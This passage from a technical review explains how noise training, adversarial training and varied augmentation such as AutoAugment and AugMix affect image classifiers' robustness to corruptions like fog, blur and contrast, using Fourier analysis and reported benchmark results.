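Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave scaled to length 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate for each wave as a colour at that wave's position in a grid, with the low frequencies in the middle.

The researchers compared ordinary training with noise training, using a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise of random strength, up to $\sigma = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet. The ordinary networks made many errors on images with added waves of all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. In a related CIFAR-10 test with random noise confined to a small block of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the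 noise-trained network.

To place the benchmark corruptions on the same scale, Yin and colleagues calculated the fraction of each change's energy that lies at high frequencies,

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2},$$

and averaged it over images and severities. $H$ is a filter that keeps the highest frequencies, a block of 27 by 27 out of the 32 by 32 in a CIFAR image. White noise would score $27^2/32^2 \approx 0.71$. Across the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, noise training tended to raise accuracy where this fraction was high and lower it where the fraction was low.

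The researchers also trained networks that apply a fixed filter to every image. The low-pass filter keeps only low frequencies, and the high-pass filter removes a thin band of the lowest ones, including the mean. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
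| Clean | 96 | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 74 | 54 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 60 | 36 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 88 | 47 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 89 | 65 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 91 | 75 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 92 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 84 | 64 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 82 | 88 |
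| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 69 | 78 |

Noise training greatly improved accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression but lowered it by 25 points on contrast, although all three belong to the digital family. In the weather family, accuracy rose 3 points on snow and fell 18 on fog. For noise training, frequency therefore explains differences within families that the family names do not.

The results on ImageNet have the same pattern. Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it on fog from 57% to 47% and on contrast from 44% to 36%. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog to 65% and on contrast to 49%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the filter changes only which frequencies reach the network. On CIFAR-10, the filter slightly lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, but far less than on noise and most blurs.

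### Where the measured results depart from the simple explanation

Noise training raised accuracy by 24 points on glass blur and 6 on Gaussian blur, but lowered it slightly on defocus blur and by 4 points on motion blur. The low-pass filter helped with all four. If noise training simply made a network ignore fine detail, it should have done the same, since every blur removes that detail. The results may differ partly because the blurs work differently. Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels, which creates a disorder somewhat like noise, while motion blur smears the picture in one direction and can remove quite slow waves along it.

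The low-pass filter keeps only a 15 by 15 block of frequencies, so it removes about 78% of the energy of white noise. Yet it raised accuracy on shot noise by only 7 points, while noise training raised it by 25. A noise-trained network must therefore have learned more than to ignore high frequencies, perhaps by learning to recognise objects despite the noise that remains at low frequencies.

Brightness is another exception. Noise training lowered accuracy on it by only 2.5 points, about as much as it lowered clean accuracy. The energy measure alone would predict the largest drop, because brightness has the lowest frequency of all the corruptions. One likely reason for the small drop is that adding a constant preserves the differences between pixels, which carry the shapes and textures.

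The energy measure also has a problem with contrast. Lowering contrast multiplies every wave by the same factor, so fine detail shrinks in the same proportion as broad areas. The change has most of its energy at low frequencies only because the picture does. Accuracy on low-contrast images may also fall because noise training teaches a network to ignore faint variation of any kind, though Yin and colleagues did not test this. At the harshest CIFAR setting, $a = 0.15$, an edge with a height of 0.4 shrinks to 0.06, which is less than the strongest training noise, so the network might treat real edges as noise.

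### Noise with the frequency profile of fog

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise can fail to protect against a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues trained models on "fog noise", which is random noise with the same typical strength at each frequency as the changes that fog makes. This lowered accuracy on fog at every severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
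|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The heat map shows that the training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as intended, but this robustness did not carry over to fog. Matching the frequencies of a corruption is therefore not enough to get transfer.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the reason is that most of a natural image's energy is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to do without high frequencies much more easily than low ones. Their filtering experiments support this, since accuracy drops much faster when they remove low frequencies than high ones. Noise that makes low frequencies unreliable therefore takes away information that the network has no good substitute for.

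A mathematical result about noise training is consistent with this asymmetry. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, expand the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the quantity that training minimises) around a clean image. For weak Gaussian noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_x),$$

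where $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H_x)$, is the sum of the curvatures along all pixel directions, so noise training penalises a loss that curves sharply when the input changes. The trace comes out the same if one adds up the curvatures along Fourier waves instead of pixels. The penalty therefore has no built-in preference for any frequency. If noise training reduces sensitivity mostly at high frequencies, the preference has to come from the images, where the low frequencies carry signals that are stronger and costlier to give up.

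The formulas suggest another reason fog noise fails. A frequency profile records how large the change is at each frequency but not how the change relates to the picture. Halving the contrast of the toy picture reduces the low wave from strength 10 to 5 and leaves its stripes in place. Noise of equal energy adds a wave of typical strength 5 with its stripes anywhere, so the resulting wave may be stronger or weaker than the original and may be shifted. A network could learn to undo a contrast change by rescaling, but rescaling can't remove random noise. Fog washes out the picture, and fog noise does not imitate this loss of contrast, which is part of fog's effect.

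A small experiment on a network's hidden activity supports the idea that the structure of a change matters as well as its size. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing and measured how motion blur changed the values in one layer. They then added random noise to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 30% to 64% when the noise matched both the size of the changes and the correlations between them, but stayed at 29% when it matched only the sizes. Even the noise that matched both helped little with other everyday corruptions.

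### Separate networks for coarse and fine detail

One possible remedy for the trade-off between high- and low-frequency corruptions is to train one network for each and combine them. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, did this with networks already trained with AugMix. They fine-tuned one network on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur and the other on contrast changes, then averaged the two networks' predictions to classify each image.

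They also gave the network for high-frequency corruptions a smoothing penalty during training. It applies to the output $F$ of each filter in the first layer and adds up the differences between neighbouring values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TV}(F) = \sum_{i,j} |F_{i,j+1} - F_{i,j}| + |F_{i+1,j} - F_{i,j}|.$$

This total variation is large when a filter responds erratically to grain or fine texture. Penalising it lowered errors on noise and blur but raised them on clean images, brightness, contrast and fog, as expected from the frequency explanation.

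Saikia and colleagues compared several pairs of networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are error rates in percent. The corruption error is a plain average over all fifteen corruptions, not divided by a baseline.

| Pair of networks | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix only | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
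| One fine-tuned on noise and blur, the other on contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| The same specialists, with the smoothing penalty on the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

Most of the improvement came from simply training on noise, blur and contrast, and Gaussian noise and contrast are also test corruptions. Using two specialists lowered the error by only another 0.6 points. The smoothing penalty lowered it by a further 2.5 points, but the comparison doesn't include a pair of generalists with the same penalty. The results therefore show that the combination works, but not that it works because the models specialise by frequency.

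On the full ImageNet, with a stronger augmentation recipe, the specialists reached a mean corruption error (mCE) of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for two identically trained networks. They also made fewer errors on clean images. On photographs of real fog, their classification error was 17.7%, compared with 19.0% for the identically trained pair.

Fine-tuning the contrast specialist on contrast changes improved its accuracy on fog, frost and brightness and left its clean error unchanged at 11.8%. It also improved accuracy on some kinds of noise and lowered it on blur, which frequency alone does not explain. Training on one low-frequency corruption can therefore help with others, but training on fog noise did not, so low-frequency robustness seems to require training on changes that resemble the real corruption in more than their frequency. Training does not have to reduce accuracy at one end of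 the frequency spectrum, since varied augmentation improved accuracy on both noise and contrast in the experiments of Yin and colleagues.

### Later tests, including transformers

Networks that depend on low frequencies from the start are a good test of this explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, although the higher ones were better predictors. As expected, even the mildest fog reduced accuracy by up to 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy on fog by up to 40%. Results on blur were mixed, because the retrained networks depended more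 on the detail that blur removes.

Pushing a network toward low frequencies has had less predictable results. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that makes its early layers respond similarly to a picture and a blurred copy of it. As expected, accuracy rose on blurs (from an average of 70.9% to 72.8%) and fell on fog (70.8% to 68.8%) and contrast (53.8% to 52.6%). But accuracy on noise, which should also have risen, fell from 51.5% to 49.6%. Nearly all of that loss came from impulse noise, on which accuracy fell by 7.5 points, while accuracy on the other three kinds barely changed. Impulse noise was also the outlier when Siedel and colleagues and Cai and colleagues compared kinds of noise.

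The largest comparison is evidence against the general claim that low-frequency networks are more robust. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. They measured how much of its clean accuracy each network keeps when it sees only low or only high frequencies. The low-frequency score had no meaningful correlation with average robustness, while the high-frequency score had a positive one. For example, a network trained with heavy augmentation and one with strong adversarial training had similar low-frequency scores (0.84 and 0.78), but their accuracies on ImageNet-C were 59.5% and 28.8%.

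These correlations are still compatible with Yin and colleagues' explanation. If relying on low frequencies helps with noise and hurts with fog, the two effects can cancel in an average over corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper also found a moderate positive correlation for the low-frequency score when they excluded adversarially trained networks. Their results are a stronger objection to promoting low-frequency features as a general way to improve robustness.

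Vision transformers and convolutional networks are sensitive to image frequencies in similar ways. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a Fourier heat map of ViT-B shows high sensitivity to high-frequency waves. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), the internal features of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, shift little under weak low-frequency perturbations but a lot under middle- and high-frequency ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found, however, that transformers resist high-frequency attacks better than convolutional networks do. These findings are compatible because a transformer can be less sensitive to high frequencies than a convolutional network is and still be more sensitive to them than to low frequencies.

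It is less clear whether noise training has the same side effects in transformers. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to their features. Adding Gaussian noise to a random square of each training picture raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 22% to 49%. Accuracy on contrast and fog also rose by about 2 points each, although the frequency explanation predicts a loss. Accuracy on Gaussian blur fell by 2 points. The noise covered only part of each picture, so the network could still learn from clean fine detail elsewhere, which may have prevented the usual losses.

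In the same study, Zhang and colleagues did find the expected trade-off with a different training method, which used small, low-resolution pictures for the first three-quarters of a transformer's training and full-size ones for the rest. They found that this made the transformer rely more on high frequencies, perhaps because the fine detail came last. Its accuracy was 4 points higher than with ordinary training on contrast and 1 point higher on fog, but 2 to 3 points lower on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur.

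Other results from transformers fit the frequency explanation less well. By the energy measure, noise and mild blur both act at high frequencies, so training on one should help with the other, but Gao and colleagues saw almost no such transfer in ViT-B/16. Wiemann and colleagues examined which parts of a picture a transformer attends to and concluded that training with Gaussian noise had made it less prone to pick up misleading large-scale features. That is hard to reconcile with a simple shift toward low frequencies, so the explanation has firmer support for convolutional networks than for transformers.

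## How noise strength and training recipe change the result

The strongest evidence that noise training transfers comes from Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C's twelve non-noise corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

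Their training objective is the usual one for noise training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and "clip" limits every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. Rusak and colleagues used this formula in a less usual training recipe. They started from a trained network and fine-tuned it at the low learning rate with which its original training had ended. They added noise to only half of the images in each batch. They also tuned the noise level $\sigma$ and found that a single level of about 0.5 worked best. Training from scratch with noise gave worse results than fine-tuning.

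The gains differ greatly between corruptions. The figures are percent accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | +8 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | +11 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | +4 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | +6 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | +6 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | −2 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 0 |
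| Elastic distortion | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | +9 |

The four blurs account for about half of the total gain, and elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression for another two fifths. Brightness, contrast and fog contribute nothing. Robustness does transfer, but mostly to corruptions that damage fine detail, as the frequency explanation predicts.

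That explanation also predicts losses on fog and contrast, and Yin and colleagues measured losses of 10 and 8 points on ImageNet. The much smaller losses in Rusak and colleagues' table may be partly due to the test files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, with Gaussian noise and tested it on ImageNet-C. When they applied the corruptions in memory, noise training lowered accuracy on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0% and on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On the published JPEG files, both accuracies changed by only 0.1 points, probably because noise training also protects against the fine-grained damage that JPEG compression adds, which offsets the loss. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, so their table may understate the harm to foggy and low-contrast pictures without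 compression damage.

Noise training can even help with fog if the pictures are simple enough. Rusak and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on fog from 50% to 91% on the handwritten digits of MNIST-C. A digit is a bold white stroke on black, so a network can perhaps learn to ignore faint variation without losing anything it needs, whereas in a foggy photograph that variation may be the only information left.

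### The best noise level depends on the goal

The best training noise, with $\sigma = 0.5$, was stronger than the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has $\sigma = 0.38$. Rusak and colleagues also tried drawing $\sigma$ at random from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses. Matching the test noise in this way gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise (67%, against 58% with the single level of 0.5), but it transferred less well to the corruptions that are not noise, where average accuracy was 45.2%, against 47.1%.

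A recent experiment shows more clearly that it helps to match the noise level in training to the level in testing. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained small networks on MNIST digits after replacing each pixel with a random value with probability $p$. They varied $p$ separately for the training and test pictures. The best training level was always close to the test level, and clean training was best only for clean tests. This is expected when training and testing use the same kind of noise, because matching the levels removes the distribution shift. No level of Gaussian noise matches blur in this way, so researchers who want transfer to blur have to find the best $\sigma$ by trial. Rusak and colleagues chose $\sigma$ using ImageNet-C itself, which makes their result slightly optimistic,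 although they compared only a handful of levels.

There is also a limit to how much noise can help. Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed mathematically that when noise has destroyed nearly all of the training pictures, a very wide network learns a simple rule. Apart from random fluctuations, its score for class $i$ on a picture $x$ with $d$ pixels depends only on

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k - \bar{x}_k),$$

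where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the average clean training picture of the class and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all classes. In other words, the network picks the class whose average picture looks most like $x$. This works fairly well for centred digits. It would work badly for photographs of dogs, which can appear anywhere in the frame and in any pose. The theory covers fully connected networks, not a ResNet-50, but it illustrates why noise that is too strong leaves a network with only crude features.

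### Adversarial noise training

Gaussian noise may not be the most useful kind of noise to train on. Rusak and colleagues therefore let a second, much smaller network design the noise while the classifier was training. They call the method adversarial noise training. The two networks have opposite goals:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

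where $p_\phi$ is the noise distribution that the second network, the generator, produces. Training goes as follows.

1. The generator turns random normal draws into noise. In the basic version it treats every pixel separately, so it can change how the noise values are distributed but cannot draw shapes.
2. The program rescales the noise to a fixed total size, about that of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. Without this limit, the generator could win simply by making the noise stronger.
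3. The generator's weights change so that the classifier's loss goes up, and then the classifier's weights change so that its loss goes down.
4. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets the generator's current noise, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions of the generator. This replay stops the classifier from forgetting kinds of noise it has already learned to handle.
5. Three times in each pass through the data, a freshly trained generator replaces the old one, in case the old one has got stuck on one kind of noise.

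The method differs from ordinary adversarial training because the generator learns one distribution of noise for all pictures instead of tailoring a perturbation to each one.

Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial noise training made the classifier much more robust to noise. The median size of the Gaussian noise needed to change the network's answer on a test picture was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after Gaussian noise training and 137 after adversarial noise training. On the twelve corruptions that are not noise, average accuracy after adversarial noise training was 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than after Gaussian noise training. That improvement is no larger than the effect of a minor design choice, since changing the number of layers in the generator moved accuracy between 46.6% and 47.7%. Without replay, accuracy was 46.5%, lower than after Gaussian noise training.

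In a second version, the generator could correlate noise across areas of 3 by 3 pixels, which produces small flecks. Accuracy on snow rose from 36% with the basic version to 39%, which makes sense because the flecks look a little like snow. But accuracy on defocus blur fell from 47% to 44%, and the average over the non-noise corruptions was 47.0%. Changing the noise mostly moved the gains from one corruption to another.

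### Noise in part of the picture

Another way to keep some of the training data clean is to add noise only inside a random square of each picture, as in the FastDINOv2 experiment. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, introduced this method:

$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \sigma\, M \odot \varepsilon).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\sigma$ is a random value between 0 and a chosen maximum. A square that covers the whole picture gives ordinary noise training. A small square with very strong noise is close to Cutout, an older augmentation that blanks out a square to make the network use the rest of the picture.

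Lopes and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on ImageNet and tested them without the extra JPEG compression. Compared with ordinary training, adding noise to the whole picture during training increased errors by 7% on fog and 5% on contrast. Adding noise in patches reduced errors by 2% on fog and 4% on contrast. On frost, noise over the whole picture reduced errors by 8%, and noise in patches reduced them by 2%.

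On CIFAR-10, training with patches of noise reduced mean corruption error on the non-noise corruptions to 85.8, relative to 100 for ordinary training. Adding noise to the whole image reduced it only to 99.5, so the robustness barely transferred on average. Clean accuracy was 96.6% with patches, 94.1% with whole-image noise and 96.2% with ordinary training.

This comparison uses different noise strengths for whole-image noise and patch noise. Lopes and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best robustness to Gaussian noise without letting clean accuracy fall below a set minimum. This kept whole-image noise weak, at $\sigma$ no higher than 0.1, but allowed $\sigma$ up to 1 in patches. Much of the advantage of patches may therefore come from leaving the rest of the image clean, which lets a network tolerate strong noise.

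The same advantage appeared in a harder task, finding and labelling all the objects in a picture. Both kinds of noise training raised the detector's score on noisy pictures from 11.6 to 26.1 (out of 100). Training with noise over the whole picture lowered the score on clean pictures from 33.2 to 29.3, while training with patches of noise raised it from 33.2 to 34.2.

### Why clean training pictures matter

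Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) test most directly how much clean pictures matter, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise to either every picture or half of them, and chose the best $\sigma$ for each method. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The two averages are calculated from their figures for the individual corruptions.

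| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise on all pictures | Noise on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| Average of the 3 noise corruptions | 52.9 | 84.6 | 89.8 |
| Average of the 12 others | 80.1 | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.3 |

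Adding noise to every training picture slightly lowered average accuracy on the other twelve corruptions, while adding it to only half the pictures clearly raised it. With half the pictures left clean, the losses on defocus and motion blur became gains. The losses on fog and contrast also shrank, but accuracy on both stayed about 10 points below that of ordinary training.

Kireev and colleagues call the underlying problem $\sigma$-overfitting. It arises because a noise vector with $d$ independent values has a length very close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR picture has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ values, so for $\sigma = 0.05$ the length is about 2.8 and varies by only about 1%. The noisy versions of a picture therefore lie on a thin shell around it. Training only on this shell doesn't ensure that a network does well inside it, where the clean picture is. Kireev and colleagues found that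 the loss of the network trained with noise on every picture was lowest near the noise level used in training, and higher for both stronger and weaker noise.

The difference was larger on 100 classes of ImageNet. With noise on every picture, the best $\sigma$ was the smallest tried, 0.001, and even that lowered average accuracy on corruptions from 47.5% to 46.7%. With noise on half the pictures, average accuracy on corruptions rose to 55.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%. The network still did worse at a noise level of 0.2 than at 0.45, so half-clean training did not remove the problem entirely.

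These networks were trained from scratch, so transfer doesn't require fine-tuning, although Rusak and colleagues got better results with it. Ford and colleagues also trained from scratch, with a random $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.4 for each picture. Rusak and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same type of network with $\sigma = 0.4$ and tested both networks on the JPEG files. Their recipe raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C by 7.9 points, compared with 3.9 for Ford and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the noise corruptions, where the gains were 19.7 and 3.7 points. On the other twelve corruptions, the gains were 4.9 and 4.0 points, so the older recipe had already produced most of the transfer, and the new one mainly improved robustness to noise itself.

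The results differ more sharply from those of Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks trained on uniform noise stayed near chance on salt-and-pepper noise. In contrast, Gaussian noise training by Rusak and colleagues raised accuracy on the closely related impulse noise from 24% to 57%. Rusak and colleagues attribute such differences to the much stronger noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. Geirhos and colleagues also reduced contrast to 30%, which makes any given amount of noise more than three times as large relative to the picture. A lack of clean pictures in training can explain only part of the failure, because it persisted in their leave-one-out test.

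### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most harmful small perturbation that a program can find for each picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The program calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks the change if it exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$. It may repeat these steps several times before the network trains on the altered image. Since this training prepares the network for the worst case, one might expect it to handle milder, random damage easily.

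Rusak and colleagues found the opposite when they tested published networks on ImageNet-C. In a ResNet-152, adversarial training cut accuracy on fog from 49.1% to 4.6% and on contrast from 42.8% to 9.3%. Average accuracy on non-noise corruptions fell from 47.9% to 35.9%. Accuracy improved noticeably only on snow and pixelation, by 3 to 4 points. This network also had an extra layer for removing noise, but the layer is probably not the cause, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another group showed the same pattern. The ResNet-50 lost 17 points on brightness, about as much as on clean images, but 40 points on fog. Its general loss of accuracy therefore explains less than half of its loss on fog.

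Ford and colleagues had argued that adversarial training should help with at least one corruption, Gaussian noise. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a picture and lies at distance $d$ from it. Noise causes an error only if it carries the picture past the boundary. The part of the noise that points toward the boundary is a single normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

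$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the clean picture. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR picture is at distance 5.5, more than twenty times as far. Even rare errors in noise therefore imply errors very close to the clean picture. Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly follow this formula, so pushing the nearest errors further away should also reduce errors in noise.

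Their tests on CIFAR-10-C supported this. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise from 59% to 83%, and average accuracy (excluding Gaussian noise) from 76.3% to 80.9%. But the argument covers only Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on fog and from 92% to 77% on contrast. Ford and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues disagree about average accuracy, but both found large losses on fog and contrast.

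A simple calculation suggests one reason for the loss of accuracy on contrast. The budget in the CIFAR-10 network was 8/255, or about 0.031, per pixel value. An attacker can darken the bright side of an edge by that much and brighten the dark side equally. This erases any edge up to 0.063 high, including the edge of height 0.06 in the earlier contrast example. A network that has learned not to depend on such edges has little left to use in a picture with contrast that low.

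Robustness to one attack does not reliably transfer to other attacks either. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack, each at a range of strengths. Three types limited changes to pixel values under different norms, one altered the image through JPEG compression, and one warped it slightly. Training against strong warping improved accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under all the other attacks. Tests at a single strength can miss such losses, so Kang and colleagues recommend testing across a wide range. They tested only attacks, so their results do not show how adversarial training affects accuracy on common corruptions.

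Kireev and colleagues replied most directly to the negative results. Earlier studies had used published networks with budgets that suited defence against attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead chose the budget that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. This budget was much smaller. The table shows percent accuracy at different $L_2$ budgets.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 0 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
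|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

The best budget, 0.1, raised the average by almost 9 points. On the twelve corruptions that are not noise, the gain was 3.7 points, about the same as from training with Gaussian noise on half of the pictures. The corruptions mostly change a picture by an $L_2$ distance of 1 to 10, so the benefit extends to changes much larger than those used in training.

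Accuracy on fog and contrast fell at every budget, and it fell further as the budget grew. It fell even at a budget of 0.01, which is less than 0.0002 per value if the attack spreads it evenly over the picture. That is far too little to erase an edge, so the loss must also have another cause. The benefit was much smaller on larger pictures. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best budget raised average accuracy on corruptions only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

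Unlike in noise training, mixing clean pictures into adversarial training made little difference to the average. AdvProp, which trains on both kinds of picture, did much better on fog. It uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial pictures, which rescale the network's internal values using statistics of the pictures that pass through them. After training, the network uses only the layers for clean pictures. In the comparison by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp averaged 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C and kept accuracy on fog at 88.2%, almost the same as ordinary training. Accuracy on contrast still fell from 76.4% to 68.6%.

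## Varied augmentation and resemblance to the test corruptions

Noise training and adversarial training each change the training images in only one way, and both tend to lower accuracy on fog and contrast. Training on many different changes can avoid that loss. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment, which applies a variety of image operations. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77% to 86%, and pixelation was the only one of the fifteen corruptions on which accuracy fell (from 73% to 71%). Perhaps the network learns something general about damaged images from this variety, but some of the training operations may also resemble the test corruptions.

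### AutoAugment and AugMix

AutoAugment uses a program to try many combinations of image operations and keep those that give the best accuracy on clean pictures held back from training. For CIFAR-10, the program kept 25 pairs of operations, each with its own strength and probability. One pair, for example, rotates the picture and then shifts it sideways. During training, every picture gets one pair at random.

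Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment's list, because both are also test corruptions. Accuracy still rose from 82% to 95% on contrast, from 90% to 95% on fog and from 54% to 86% on impulse noise. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 44% to 57% on contrast and from 57% to 65% on fog, but fell from 37% to 34% on zoom blur. AutoAugment can also stretch or even out the range of brightness values, which is much like reversing a contrast change. If these operations stayed in, the network may still have had some exposure to contrast changes during training.

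AugMix uses random mixtures of nine basic operations instead of a learned list. Five are geometric (rotation, plus shears and shifts in two directions), and four change colours or brightness values, for example by inverting the brightest pixels ("solarize"). Each training picture $x$ goes through these steps.

1. The program copies the picture three times.
2. It applies a random chain $g_i$ of one to three operations to each copy.
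3. It averages the three results, using random weights $w_i$ that sum to 1.
4. It blends this average with the original picture, using a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, g_i(x).$$

5. It repeats the process to get a second mixture. The training loss then includes a penalty for giving different predictions for the original and the two mixtures.

The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of predicted probabilities are from their average. Blending with the original keeps the picture recognisable even after a harsh chain of operations.

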